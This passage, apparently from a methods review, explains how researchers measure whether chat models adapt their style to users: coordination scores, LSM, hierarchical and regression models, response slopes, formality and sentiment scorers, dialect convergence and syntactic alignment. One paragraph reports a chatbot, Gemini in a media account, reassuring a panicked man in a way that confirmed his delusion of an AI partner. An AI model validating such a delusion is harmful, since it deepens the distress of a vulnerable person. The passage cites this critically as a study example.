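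It also helps to publish the share of turns that contain each category, separately for humans and for each model. If a model outscores humans on negation and also writes far fewer negations, the first explanation to check is the model's usual writing habits. When messages are too short for meaningful percentages, researchers can record only whether each category occurs and compare that with how often the writer normally uses it, as the coordination score does.

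## Measuring which speaker adapts to the other

*Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes a telephone experiment in which callers asked shopkeepers, "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock". The "at" looks copied from the question, but some shopkeepers would say "at" however a caller phrased it. To distinguish copying from habit, one has to know how often the shopkeepers normally say "at".

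The coordination score makes this comparison for recorded conversations:

coordination score = P(reply has the feature | preceding turn had it) − P(reply has the feature)

The first term is the share of replies with the feature among those that follow a turn with the feature. The second is the share among all replies. Doyle and Frank (2016), in *Investigating the Sources of Linguistic Alignment in Conversation*, give an example in which Bob replies to 20 messages from Alice:

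| Alice's message | Bob's reply has a pronoun | Bob's reply has none |
|---|---|---|
| Has a pronoun | 8 | 2 |
| Has none | 5 | 5 |

Bob uses a pronoun in 8 of 10 replies to Alice's messages that contain one, and in 13 of 20 replies overall, so his score is 0.80 − 0.65, or 0.15. A score of zero would mean that Alice's pronouns made no difference, and a negative score would mean divergence. The table doesn't show how Alice adapts to Bob. Measuring that requires the same counts for her replies to his messages, and the result may be quite different.

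The score also detects divergence that LSM for a whole conversation would miss. If Alice used pronouns in half of her messages and Bob used them exactly when she had not, his coordination score would be −0.5, although their overall rates would be about equal.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee applied the coordination score to about 220,000 exchanges from 617 films and found convergence on all nine of LSM's word classes. Blevins and colleagues used film dialogues from the same collection but measured them with LSM. They found that real replies were closer to the preceding turn than random replies were on only one class. Their sample of 1,000 conversations was much smaller, which makes weak effects harder to detect. The choice of measure probably matters too, because the coordination score compares each speaker with their own habits and LSM does not.

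### The quantifier case again

The largest Llama base model appeared to over-converge on quantifiers in DailyDialog when measured by LSM. Blevins and colleagues reported that it underused quantifiers at a rate of 28.6 per cent after turns with a quantifier and 24.1 per cent after turns without one. The coordination score requires the rate at which the model's replies contain a quantifier, which is slightly different from the rate of underuse.

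Suppose that those shares were also 28.6 and 24.1 per cent, and that 27 per cent of the preceding turns had a quantifier, as 27 per cent of the human replies did. The model would then use a quantifier in 0.27 × 28.6 + 0.73 × 24.1 = 25.3 per cent of all its replies, and its score would be 0.286 − 0.253, or about 0.03. Blevins later computed a quantifier score of 0.084 for the human speakers in DailyDialog. On the assumed figures, the model would therefore adapt less than people do, despite its higher LSM.

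The result also depends on which replies go into the baseline. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used only Bob's replies to Alice, and they dropped pairs with fewer than ten cases in any relevant count. Most chatbot conversations are too short for this, so researchers must combine many of them. If the baseline is the model's average over all its users, the score also reflects differences between conversations. For example, a user who is troubleshooting writes "it doesn't start" and the reply includes "if it does not start", while recipe requests and their replies contain few negations. A baseline from the same conversation removes this effect, but it also hides copying when the model adopts a user's habits in its first reply and keeps them.

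### Little room for a high score

The score cannot exceed 1 − P(reply has the feature). A speaker who uses a preposition in 95 per cent of replies can score at most 0.05 for prepositions, even if every reply to a turn with a preposition also contains one.

Long replies reach such percentages by chance. Doyle and Frank found that about 2 per cent of the words in telephone calls and on Twitter are negations. If every word had a 0.02 chance of being a negation, 20 per cent of 11-word turns and 80 per cent of 80-word turns would contain one. The median GPT-4o reply in the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied had 271 tokens. With the same 0.02 chance, 99.6 per cent of 271-word replies would contain a negation, so the score could not exceed 0.004. Real negations are less evenly spread, so the limit is usually higher. ChatGPT scored 0.213 for negation in Blevins's data, which is possible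 only if at least a fifth of its replies had none.

How often the *partner* uses the feature matters as well. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, show that the score equals

(1 − P(preceding turn had it)) × (P(reply has it | preceding turn had it) − P(reply has it | preceding turn did not))

For Bob, this is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.15 again. If Alice put a pronoun in 90 per cent of her messages and Bob reacted as before, his score would fall to 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03.

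This makes it hard to compare a chat model's score with its users' scores. In an invented example, a user has a quantifier in 30 per cent of messages and a model has one in 80 per cent of its much longer replies. Each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to use a quantifier when the other has just used one. The model scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the user 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The model's score is more than three times as high, although both react by the same number of percentage points. Blevins found that ChatGPT's function-word scores were about twice its users', and part of that difference could arise this way.

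### Using odds and pooling the pairs

Doyle and colleagues propose working with odds instead, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bob's odds of using a pronoun are 1 to 1 after a message without one and 4 to 1 after a message with one, so they quadruple. They would also quadruple if they rose from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, although the probability would rise only from 0.90 to 0.97. Their measure is the logarithm of this factor of four, which is 1.39 in both cases. The measure is zero when there is no reaction, and it has no upper limit.

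Researchers estimate how much each speaker adapts to the other by using a hierarchical model, a statistical method that analyses all pairs of speakers together. When a user and a chatbot exchange only two messages each, the raw percentages for that pair are almost useless. The model treats pairs as similar unless there is strong evidence that they differ, so it pulls extreme estimates toward the average. Researchers can therefore keep short conversations that they would otherwise have to drop.

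To test the method, Doyle and colleagues simulated conversations between 500 pairs of speakers, with about five exchanges each and a known amount of adaptation. The hierarchical method recovered this amount whether the feature was rare or common, while the coordination score became less sensitive to true adaptation as the feature became more common. In a further simulation, LSM was highest when nobody adapted, because all the simulated speakers had the same habits and any reaction to a partner moved their overall rates apart.

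Doyle and colleagues also used both methods to test whether Twitter users adapt more to someone with at least 100 times as many followers. The coordination score showed no such effect in any of 14 word classes, but the hierarchical method showed it in five classes and the opposite effect in one, the class that contains "we" and "us".

### When long turns get long replies

A more sensitive measure can also be more sensitive to the wrong thing. People often answer long turns at length and short ones briefly, and this alone can produce a high score. The following arithmetic uses invented numbers:

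| | Short exchanges (half) | Long exchanges (half) | All exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding turn has a negation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reply has a negation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both have one | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Reply has one, given that the preceding turn did | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Coordination score | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Within each group, the reply does not depend on the preceding turn, so the score is zero. When the groups are combined, a negation in the preceding turn makes it more likely that the exchange is long, and long replies are more likely to contain a negation. The combined score is 0.18, which is higher than Bob's. Using odds doesn't remove this effect, because they rise from 0.32/0.68 to 0.68/0.32, a factor of 4.5. The hierarchical measure would be about 1.5, again higher than Bob's. Combining troubleshooting and recipe conversations would have the same effect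 if both speakers used negations often in one kind and rarely in the other.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, re-examined studies that had reported strong style accommodation and attributed a significant part of it to speakers matching each other's length. They propose a measure of how well the preceding turn's style predicts the reply's style once the lengths are known. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, found in two datasets that the reported effect of social power vanished or reversed when they controlled for features such as utterance length. This casts doubt on the Twitter result as well, since the hierarchical method records only whether each message contains a style feature and ignores the message's length.

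One of the checks in the film study also may not rule out length matching. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared each turn with the other character's next reply and with the reply after that. Scores were always lower for the later reply, which rules out topic as the only cause. But length matching would produce the same drop if neighbouring turns match in length more closely than distant ones.

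Counting words rather than messages avoids much of the problem. Doyle and Frank revised the hierarchical method to use the share of a reply's words that belong to the class. If 2 per cent of words are negations in both short and long replies, the revised method finds no adaptation in the example above. In simulations with replies of 1 to 50 words, its estimates were accurate at every length, while the original method's varied greatly. When Doyle and Frank applied the revised method to telephone calls and Twitter, they found that people adapted mostly by repeating their partner's exact words. They found little sign that one person's "a" made the other's "the" more likely, and a single score for all articles would not show this.

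Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, reviewed 25 measures and came to a different conclusion. They recommend the original hierarchical method or a regression like that of Xu and colleagues, and they say length can confound the word-based method because it uses raw counts. That objection seems too strong, since the method relates each count to the total number of words. Length would still confound it if the rate per word changed with length, for instance because short replies are often just "Thanks!" For chat models, whose replies range from one line to several pages, the original method is the riskier choice.

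A regression can control for length directly. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues used this one for their Reddit conversations:

reply's style = β0 + β1 × preceding comment's style + β2 × preceding comment's length + β3 × reply's length + β4 × number of earlier replies to the same person + community effect

The coefficient β1 measures accommodation. If style is formality scored from 0 to 1 and β1 is 0.2, a comment that is 0.1 more formal gets a reply that is 0.02 more formal, among comments and replies of the same length. The community effect accounts for some forums being more formal than others. In their data, the relation flattened when the preceding comment was above average in formality or function words, so a single β1 understates accommodation to some comments and overstates it to others.

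Because the regression controls for the reply's length, it doesn't measure one way chat models accommodate users, which is replying briefly to brief messages. Researchers should report this separately. The equation also has no term for topic, so a formal reply to a comment about tax law may look like accommodation when the subject prompted the formality.

### How far a writer moves toward the reader

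All these measures describe how strongly a writer reacts. *Finding Zelig in Text* (Jones, Cotterill and colleagues, 2014) describes the Zelig Quotient, named after a Woody Allen film about a human chameleon. It measures how much of the distance to the reader's style a writer covers. For a single feature, it is the writer's movement from their usual style divided by the distance they would have to move to match the reader.

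If articles normally make up 4 per cent of a model's words and 8 per cent of a user's, the model's quotient is 0.5 when it writes to this user with 6 per cent articles. At 8 per cent the quotient is 1, at 9 per cent it is 1.25 because the model has gone past the user's rate, and at 3 per cent it is −0.25. Of the measures in this section, only the quotient distinguishes matching a user exactly from overdoing it, so it is useful for testing whether models exaggerate. It becomes unstable when the two styles are alike from the start. If the user's rate were 4.1 per cent, a chance increase of 0.2 points in the model's rate would give a quotient of 2.

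Jones and colleagues combine nine word classes by treating each style as a point in nine dimensions and measuring the distance that remains between writer and reader. On three online forums, the typical quotient was about −0.4, and they concluded that divergence is common. Chance alone could produce similar figures. Suppose two members differ only in articles, by 4 percentage points, and one happens to use 4 points more pronouns than usual when writing to the other. The distance between them grows from 4 to √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, and the quotient is 1 − 5.7/4 = −0.41, although the writer's use of articles has not moved away from the reader's. This is likely to happen when one member has written only a few posts to another. The forums also didn't record who was answering whom, so Jones and colleagues assumed that each post answered the one before it unless it quoted someone else.

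The comparison between members is more convincing. Members with a low reputation had higher quotients than leading members on all three forums, as accommodation theory predicts. Chance could explain this difference only if chance movement was larger among the leading members.

### A regression run in both directions

Chen and colleagues instead built the within-versus-between gap into a regression. They counted ten classes of function words in each message and compared the resulting profiles with cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between the classes, so two messages score 1 even if every class is twice as frequent in one as in the other.

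Each message enters the regression twice, once with its similarity to the partner's preceding message and once with its similarity to a random message from another conversation:

similarity = β0 + β1 × own + β2 × turn + β3 × own × turn + u + e

"Own" is 1 for the real partner and 0 for the random one. "Turn" is the position in the conversation minus the average position.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
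|---|---|---|
| β0 | Similarity to a random partner at the average turn | 0.50 |
| β1 | Within-versus-between gap at the average turn | 0.06 |
| β2 | Change per turn in similarity to a random partner | 0.00 |
| β3 | Change per turn in the gap | 0.01 |
| u | How far this conversation lies above or below the others | Varies |
| e | Variation that the other terms leave unexplained | Varies |

With these values, a message at the average turn has a similarity of 0.56 to the real partner and 0.50 to a random one. Three turns later, the similarities are 0.59 and 0.50. The term *u* is needed because messages from one conversation are not independent. In a subsample of 500 conversations, differences between conversations accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in similarity.

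Chen and colleagues ran the regression once for users' messages, comparing each with the model's previous reply, and once for the model's replies, comparing each with the user's previous message. Both are needed because a regression on users' messages alone can show a positive β1 when only the model has changed its style. For example, if a user writes slang throughout and the model picks it up in its first reply, the user's second message will resemble that reply.

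Running the analysis in both directions reveals such cases but doesn't fully resolve them. In the slang example, β1 is positive in both directions because cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first. A larger β1 on the model's side, such as the 0.068 versus 0.037 that Chen and colleagues found, suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model adapts more.

The direction of adaptation is clear only in the model's first reply, because the user has not yet read anything the model wrote in that conversation. Chen and colleagues left this reply out of the main regression so that both sides would cover the same turns. When they included it, the model's β3 changed from 0.0002 to −0.005. The negative value mostly reflects an unusually close match in the first reply, rather than the model drifting away from its users.

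The regression has no term for length, so length matching can affect it too. Profiles based on few words are erratic and tend to resemble other texts less. If long messages get long replies, the texts of real partners are both long more often than those of random partners. This would widen the similarity gap between real and random partners even if nobody adapted. β1 also includes any similarity that comes from a shared topic.

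Some real accommodation doesn't show up in the gap. If a user gradually takes on the style that the model uses with everyone, the user's messages become more similar to the model's replies in every conversation, which raises β2 and leaves β3 at zero. Chen and colleagues link part of users' growing similarity to their falling use of "I", which is rare in GPT-4o's replies. But if "I" is rare in most of its replies, the decline should appear mainly in β2.

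The regression and the coordination score can therefore produce different results for the same kind of conversation. Chen and colleagues found that users' gap widened over time, while Blevins found no consistent trend in coordination scores. Blevins says the two findings are compatible because steady coordination at every turn would add up to growing similarity. Steady coordination could have that effect, but it doesn't have to, because two writers' rates can rise and fall together without getting any closer.

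## Measuring whether formality and sentiment follow the user's

Formality and sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) are harder to measure than function words because no short list of words defines them. Researchers first need a scorer that turns each message into a number, and every scorer makes errors that matter for chatbot replies.

### Scoring formality

One method counts parts of speech. Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele proposed the best-known version, the F-measure, in 1999:

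F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is a percentage of all the words, so the result lies between 0 and 100. The idea is that formal writing uses nouns and adjectives to name things explicitly, while casual talk relies on words such as "it" and "there", which only make sense in context.

The F-measure can give badly misleading scores for short texts and lists. The shopping list "flour, butter, brown sugar, vanilla extract" scores 100 because it contains only nouns and an adjective. "We regret that we cannot help you" scores 7 because six of its seven words are pronouns and verbs. Chatbots write many lists and headings, so a reply can score as more formal when only its layout has changed.

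*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) combines six other features, including word length and words of Latin origin. These features depend on the topic. An answer about the heart, for example, will probably contain "ventricle" no matter who asks. They also depend on the setting. The models' replies were most formal in a school setting and least formal in a vlog, so an experiment on users' formality has to keep the setting fixed.

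Another method is to train a classifier on texts that people have rated for formality. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues scored their Reddit comments with one that gives each text a number from 0 to 1. On blogs and question-and-answer sites, its scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with human ratings. But nearly all assistant replies have capital letters, full stops and complete sentences, which are signs of formality in online comments. Most replies could score near the top of the scale, which would hide differences between them.

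Researchers can also ask a language model to rate the texts. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the formality of model-written texts from 0 to 1. In English, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77, close to the 0.81 between two sets of human ratings. In Russian, the correlation was only 0.37. These figures are rough because they rest on 30 texts per language, but they suggest that researchers should check a rater separately in other languages even if it works in English.

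### Scoring sentiment

The simplest sentiment scorers count words from lists of positive and negative terms. This method can score sympathy as negative. In the reply "I'm so sorry you lost your dog. That must hurt", three of the ten words ("sorry", "lost" and "hurt") would be on most negative lists, although the reply is kind. Stock phrases cause the opposite error, since a chatbot that opens every answer with "Great question!" will seem cheerful whatever the user's mood.

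Emotion classifiers use the whole sentence. A popular one, trained on a collection of Reddit comments called GoEmotions, gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of 27 emotions and for "neutral". The scores measure confidence, not strength, so a text that scores 0.9 for sadness is very likely to express sadness, but the sadness could be mild. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), a study of companion chatbots, kept eight of the 27 emotions, such as joy, anger and sadness. "Caring" was not among them, so a comforting reply could register only as something else.

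Language models can also rate sentiment and take context into account. But when the same model writes the replies and rates them, any blind spot it has will affect both.

### The response slope

The response slope is the change in a model's style for each unit of change in the user's style, with the request held fixed. Suppose a user makes the same request twice, once at 20 on a formality scale from 0 to 100 and once at 80, and the replies score 62 and 74. Then

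slope = (74 − 62) / (80 − 20) = 0.2

When the request becomes more formal, the reply's formality rises by a fifth as much. A similarity score would make the model look like a close match for formal users, because the gap between request and reply shrinks from 42 points to 6, but the model is mostly writing in its usual formal style.

Three other invented models show how far similarity and slope can disagree:

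| Model | Reply to the casual request (20) | Reply to the formal request (80) | Gaps | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 62 | 74 | 42, 6 | 0.2 |
| Same voice for everyone | 80 | 80 | 60, 0 | 0 |
| Follows the user, but more formally | 40 | 100 | 20, 20 | 1 |
| Moves away from the user | 74 | 62 | 54, 18 | −0.2 |

Even the model that diverges comes closer to formal users than the one that follows its users exactly.

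Ratings of how well a reply fits the user have the same weakness, because a chatbot that wrote "haha" to everyone would do well with a casual user. *LikeBench* (2025) includes a rubric for matching formality, with sample replies to a user who writes "I just watched 40 year old virgin movie, lmao". The sample worth 5 points begins with "Haha" and includes "xD", while a stiff summary that names the director gets 2.

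Chu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between users' emotion scores and the chatbots', and tested whether the average, 0.46, was above zero. This test was certain to succeed because emotion scores are never negative, so cosine similarity can't be negative either, and even two unrelated messages would tend to score above zero. Their regression slopes, described below, are much more informative.

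A slope also removes errors that affect both replies equally. If a scorer rates every reply 10 points too high, the difference between two replies stays the same. Errors that vary with the user's style remain. For example, formal requests may get bulleted lists while casual ones get paragraphs, and the scorer may misjudge the two formats by different amounts.

A regression will underestimate the slope if the scorer is erratic on short messages, because users will seem to vary more than they do. If the replies already score at the top of the scale, their scores can't rise with the user's. The slope also doesn't measure the model's usual style, so researchers should report the average formality of its replies as well.

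### Formal and casual requests

Van Koevering and Field also measured formality in their experiment with requests written in two styles. The two versions of the email requests differed by about 15 points on the F-measure. GPT-4's replies to them averaged 60.2 and 63.1, about 3 points apart, which gives a slope of roughly 0.2. The difference between replies was 1.8 points for job applications and statistically unclear for the 27 resignation letters.

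They concluded that simple mirroring could not explain the differences between replies, partly because a prompt's formality accounted for so little of the variation in the reply's formality (8 per cent for emails). This argument is weak because emails to a professor and to a friend differ in formality however the request is worded, and such differences lower the percentage even if every reply follows its prompt. The percentage can be very low even when the slope is 0.2.

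Not every aspect of tone followed the user's. Politeness markers were 7 to 60 times as common in one version of the prompts as in the other, but the replies were about equally polite. This may be because most replies were drafts addressed to someone else, and a resignation letter should be polite however the user asks for it. The slope of 0.2 may therefore not apply to ordinary chat, where replies are addressed to the user.

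The most thorough experiment is by Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They took 287 requests and wrote each in standard American English, in informal and formal English, and in six regional or ethnic varieties. They calculated a response slope, the convergence ratio, by dividing the difference between the replies by the difference between the requests.

Style here means how often a text uses a feature out of the times it could have. For example, African American English can drop the "-s" from a verb, as in "my sister, who keep dragging me". Writing "keeps" there would count as a time the text could have used this feature but didn't. Kou and colleagues ignored quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request, so a model got no credit for repeating the user's phrase.

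In five deployed chatbots, the ratio for informal English was at most 0.053, meaning the replies shifted at most about a twentieth as far as the requests. Among 17 openly available models, final or late-stage versions ranged from −0.008 to 0.036. Formal requests had more effect, at least in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies, its ratio was 0.141 for formal English and 0.009 for informal English. A study that only made requests more formal would overestimate how closely this model follows casual users.

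These small ratios don't contradict the strong matching of function words that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues measured similarity, which a shared topic can raise. They also looked at different features, and a model could adjust its pronouns to a user without picking up any slang.

### Dialect, spelling and mistakes

An earlier study is Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted how many of ten distinctive features per variety survived in the replies:

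| Variety | Features kept |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish, African American, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican | 2–4% |

Like a similarity score, the figure for British English can't separate accommodation from the model's default style. All eight of the grammatical features that the model kept are also correct in American English, so a model that wrote American English to everyone would have kept them too. Spelling distinguishes the two varieties better, and the share of texts with British spelling was about 40 percentage points lower in the replies than in the messages. Some of the other retained features were words repeated from the user's letter, such as "nyama choma", a Kenyan dish of grilled meat that would be hard to avoid naming in a reply.

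Kou and colleagues' design avoids both problems, because it compares replies to the same request in two varieties and leaves out longer copied phrases. The five deployed chatbots still responded quite differently to different varieties:

| User's variety | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|
| African American English | At most 0.009 |
| British spelling | 0.089 to 0.207 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.116 to 0.502 |

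The ratios for spelling and Pidgin use features per 100 words, so they are only roughly comparable with the first row. Pidgin's ratio is still strikingly high, perhaps because it differs enough from standard English that models treat it as another language and answer in it.

OLMo-2-7B can use features of African American English much more often than it does by default. When Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's variety, it used that variety's features at 57 per cent of the rate in real texts, compared with 1 per cent without the request. Using them more often would not necessarily be better for users. Fleisig and colleagues found that instructing GPT-3.5 to imitate a user's variety made its replies more stereotyped.

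A model that recognises a dialect doesn't necessarily use it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave models five turns from recorded interviews and had them write the sixth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at recognising the dialect's grammar when it reasoned before answering, but it also used the dialect least in that mode. All the models used the dialect less than the human speakers did. The experiment had no standard-English version of the interviews, so it measures how much the models used the dialect, not how much the speakers' dialect affected that use.

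Models also don't seem to copy spelling or grammar mistakes. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens translated Chinese users' requests into English of varying quality, some of it full of errors, and sent 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. Worse prompts did not systematically lead to more such errors in the replies. But when a language model rated three models' replies, prompts with poor organisation or a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses.

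Zhou and colleagues describe this as mirroring. It may partly be a sensible response, since a prompt with few details gives the model less to work with. The rater was also only moderately reliable, as its scores for essays by English learners had a correlation of 0.47 with the writers' known level.

The same paired design would work for lower case and emoji, which are easy to count. A researcher could remove a request's capital letters, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many sentences in the reply begin in lower case.

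### Positive and negative tone

The 2025 experiment on emotional framing is by Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*. It put 52 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative wordings. GPT-4 then labelled each of its own answers:

| Wording of the question | Positive answer | Neutral answer | Negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
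| Neutral | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| Negative | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

With answers scored 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative, the average is 0.04 for neutral questions, 0.48 for positive ones and 0.23 for negative ones. Negative wording therefore also made the answers more positive than neutral wording did. Bardol calls this an "emotional rebound", in which the model comforts a frustrated user. A single slope from negative to positive wording would hide this effect.

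The labels don't support that interpretation. GPT-4 labeled its own answer's position on the question as affirmative, negative or neutral, which has little to do with mood. The wordings weren't very emotional either. The negative version of a question about coffee was "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" An answer that agrees with this doubt might count as affirmative, so the supposed rebound could be agreement with the user.

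The published figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a total of 21 negative answers, but the percentages in the table correspond to 13. Bardol says that tone had almost no effect on answers about sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, but in the table for those topics, 67 per cent of negative questions and none of the positive ones received negative answers.

Better evidence on mood comes from Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. In their experiment, 334 people each had three short conversations with GPT-4 on assigned topics, from gratitude to hurt feelings. A separate copy of GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each side from 0 to 10. The results fit this line:

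chatbot's sentiment = 3.9 + 0.59 × user's sentiment

The line predicts a chatbot sentiment of 5.1 for a gloomy user at 2, and 8.6 for a cheerful user at 8. Its slope is the same for both, but the gap between chatbot and user is 3.1 points for the gloomy user and only 0.6 for the cheerful one, so someone using a similarity score would wrongly conclude that the chatbot adapted only to cheerful people. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90 per cent of cases.

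The figure of 0.59 probably overstates how much a chat model follows its user's mood. The topic varied between conversations, and both user and model will use sadder words when discussing hurt feelings than when discussing gratitude. The relationship still held within every topic, but influence ran both ways, with each side's sentiment predicting the other's next message about equally well. Heffner and colleagues also told the model to be "an empathic and therapeutic chatbot", an instruction most chat models don't get.

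Chu and colleagues measured how much a companion chatbot's expression of each emotion changed with the user's, using more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that users had posted on Reddit. For each unit of change in the user's score, the chatbot's score changed more for positive emotions (0.33 for joy and 0.31 for love) than for negative ones (0.17 for sadness, 0.11 for anger and 0.09 for fear). These results may not be typical of everyday use, because people tend to post unusual conversations.

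### Copying a mood and responding to it

A slope for sadness can combine two different reactions, copying the user's mood and responding to it. If someone writes, "I failed my driving test again," a chatbot that copied the mood would answer, "Ugh, now I feel awful too." One that responded to it might say, "I'm sorry, that's so disappointing. Do you want to go over what happened?" Only the first is a sad reply, but both contain negative words, and both would raise the slope if the model answered a cheerful version of the message cheerfully.

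Some chatbots copy negative moods. In one screenshot that Chu and colleagues collected, a companion chatbot answers an insult with "screams in rage". But their slope of 0.17 for sadness doesn't show how often the chatbots expressed sadness of their own and how often they offered sympathy.

A wider set of emotion labels allows a more detailed comparison. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used all 28 GoEmotions labels on conversations between simulated users and Replika, a companion chatbot. The users' most common labels were neutral, approval, desire and confusion, while Replika's were curiosity and caring. A similarity measure would count this as a mismatch, but asking questions and offering support can be a good way to respond to someone who is confused. These are overall totals, so they don't show whether Replika became more caring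 when a user was upset.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, rewards a reply for matching the user's excitement and pace, but applies this criterion only when the user's mood is positive or turns positive.

A reply can also follow the user in one respect and not in another. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a media report about a man who believed he had an AI partner and wrote to Google's Gemini in a panic because he couldn't reach her. The chatbot, whose replies were usually longer, answered in a few short sentences, including "You have reached me. I am right here." The reply's short length matched some of the message's urgency, but its tone was calm. It was still unsuitable because it confirmed his delusion, a kind of failure that sentiment scores can't detect.

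To separate copying a user's mood from responding to it, researchers could score the emotion that the chatbot expresses as its own separately from the sympathy it shows. They would also need pairs of messages that differ only in mood. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) creates suitable pairs by adding a single emotional sentence before a question, without changing the question's facts or numbers.

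There still seems to be no good measurement of this kind for current chat models. Bardol tested versions of GPT-4, as did Heffner and colleagues, and the screenshots date from 2022 and 2023. Newer experiments on emotional prompts often measure answer quality instead. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), for example, ChatGPT improved its answers more when people praised it than when they stayed neutral, and *Mind Your Tone* (2026) compares the accuracy of answers to polite and rude prompts. A model could give better answers to friendly users without sounding friendlier itself.

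## Measuring syntax and overall writing style

A model could copy a user's sentence structure while keeping its usual formality and function words. Some measures can be used to check for this by comparing the grammar of two texts, and others compare their overall style. Both capture more of style than a word count does, but their scores are harder to interpret.

### Shared grammatical patterns

A parser is a program that breaks each sentence into grammatical rules. One rule, for example, builds a noun phrase out of a shorter noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. "A walk in the park" and "some time with friends" both follow it, so two speakers can use the same rule with no words in common.

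Kandra and colleagues looked at the syntactic rules that a GPT-4o persona used in the second half of a conversation. They tested whether its partner had used those rules more often in the first half of that conversation than a different speaker had in the first half of another.

The researchers controlled for several other explanations. They counted only repetition of the partner's earlier rules, not of the speaker's own. In a regression, they adjusted for how common each rule was and how many different rules the partner had used, because someone who has used many rules is more likely to have used any given one. They also removed repeated wording, rules that occurred only once and a few extremely common rules.

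The regression coefficient for having the real partner was 0.198 for GPT-4o and 0.228 for people in the Switchboard telephone calls. This means the odds that the earlier speaker had used the rule were 22 and 26 per cent higher, respectively, when that speaker was the real partner. For a typical rule, the probability rises from about 11.6 to 13.8 per cent in the GPT-4o conversations and from 5.1 to 6.3 per cent in the human ones.

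Kandra and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o adapts about as much as people do. But the standard error of its coefficient is 0.056, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.09 and 0.31, and GPT-4o might adapt less than half as strongly as people or more strongly than they do. The effect was also weaker for common rules. For a rule 2.7 times as common as a typical one, the coefficient falls to about 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for people. The researchers suspect this is because their method records only whether a speaker used a rule, not how often. Nearly everyone uses the common rules at least once, so speakers share them with strangers almost as often as with their real partners.

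In a second experiment, a "smooth and reassuring" persona talked to an "analytical and precise" one 520 times, again about what makes a day good. After dropping 14 repetitive conversations, the researchers split the rest into 200-word sections and compared how often each persona used each rule. The difference shrank throughout the conversations, and fastest at the start.

This experiment shows when the change happens, but it has a weaker control. Over a long conversation, both copies might drop their assigned styles and return to GPT-4o's usual one, which would make them more alike even if neither adapted to the other. The first experiment largely avoids this problem, because a speaker who returned to the usual style would also become more like the strangers. Letting each persona talk to a copy of itself would show how much its style drifts when its partner has the same assigned style. Kandra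 and colleagues generated such conversations, but used them only to check that the personas' grammar differed.

### Sentence complexity

Speakers' sentences can also become similar in complexity, even if they use different constructions. Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Convergence of Syntactic Complexity in Conversation*, found this within single-topic stretches of human conversations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, looked for it across whole conversations, including some with chatbots.

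They explain their measures with the German sentence "Es gibt drei Runden" ("There are three rounds"). A parser links each word to the word it depends on, and links the main verb to an imaginary starting point before the first word:

| Word | Position | Depends on | Length of link | Links from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gibt ("are") | 2 | Starting point (0) | 2 | 1 |
| Es ("there") | 1 | gibt | 1 | 2 |
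| Runden ("rounds") | 4 | gibt | 2 | 2 |
| drei ("three") | 3 | Runden | 1 | 3 |

Tree depth is the largest number of links between the starting point and any word, which is 3 here. Average dependency length is (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4, or 1.5, and a long clause between a subject and its verb would increase it. Wang, Chen and colleagues also used a score that combines sentence length with tree depth, and the share of links longer than three words.

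The chatbot conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Most are very short, and those in English average fewer than two turns per side. The researchers kept those with at least eight turns per side, which left 7,850 English and 234 German conversations, under 2 per cent of those available in the two languages.

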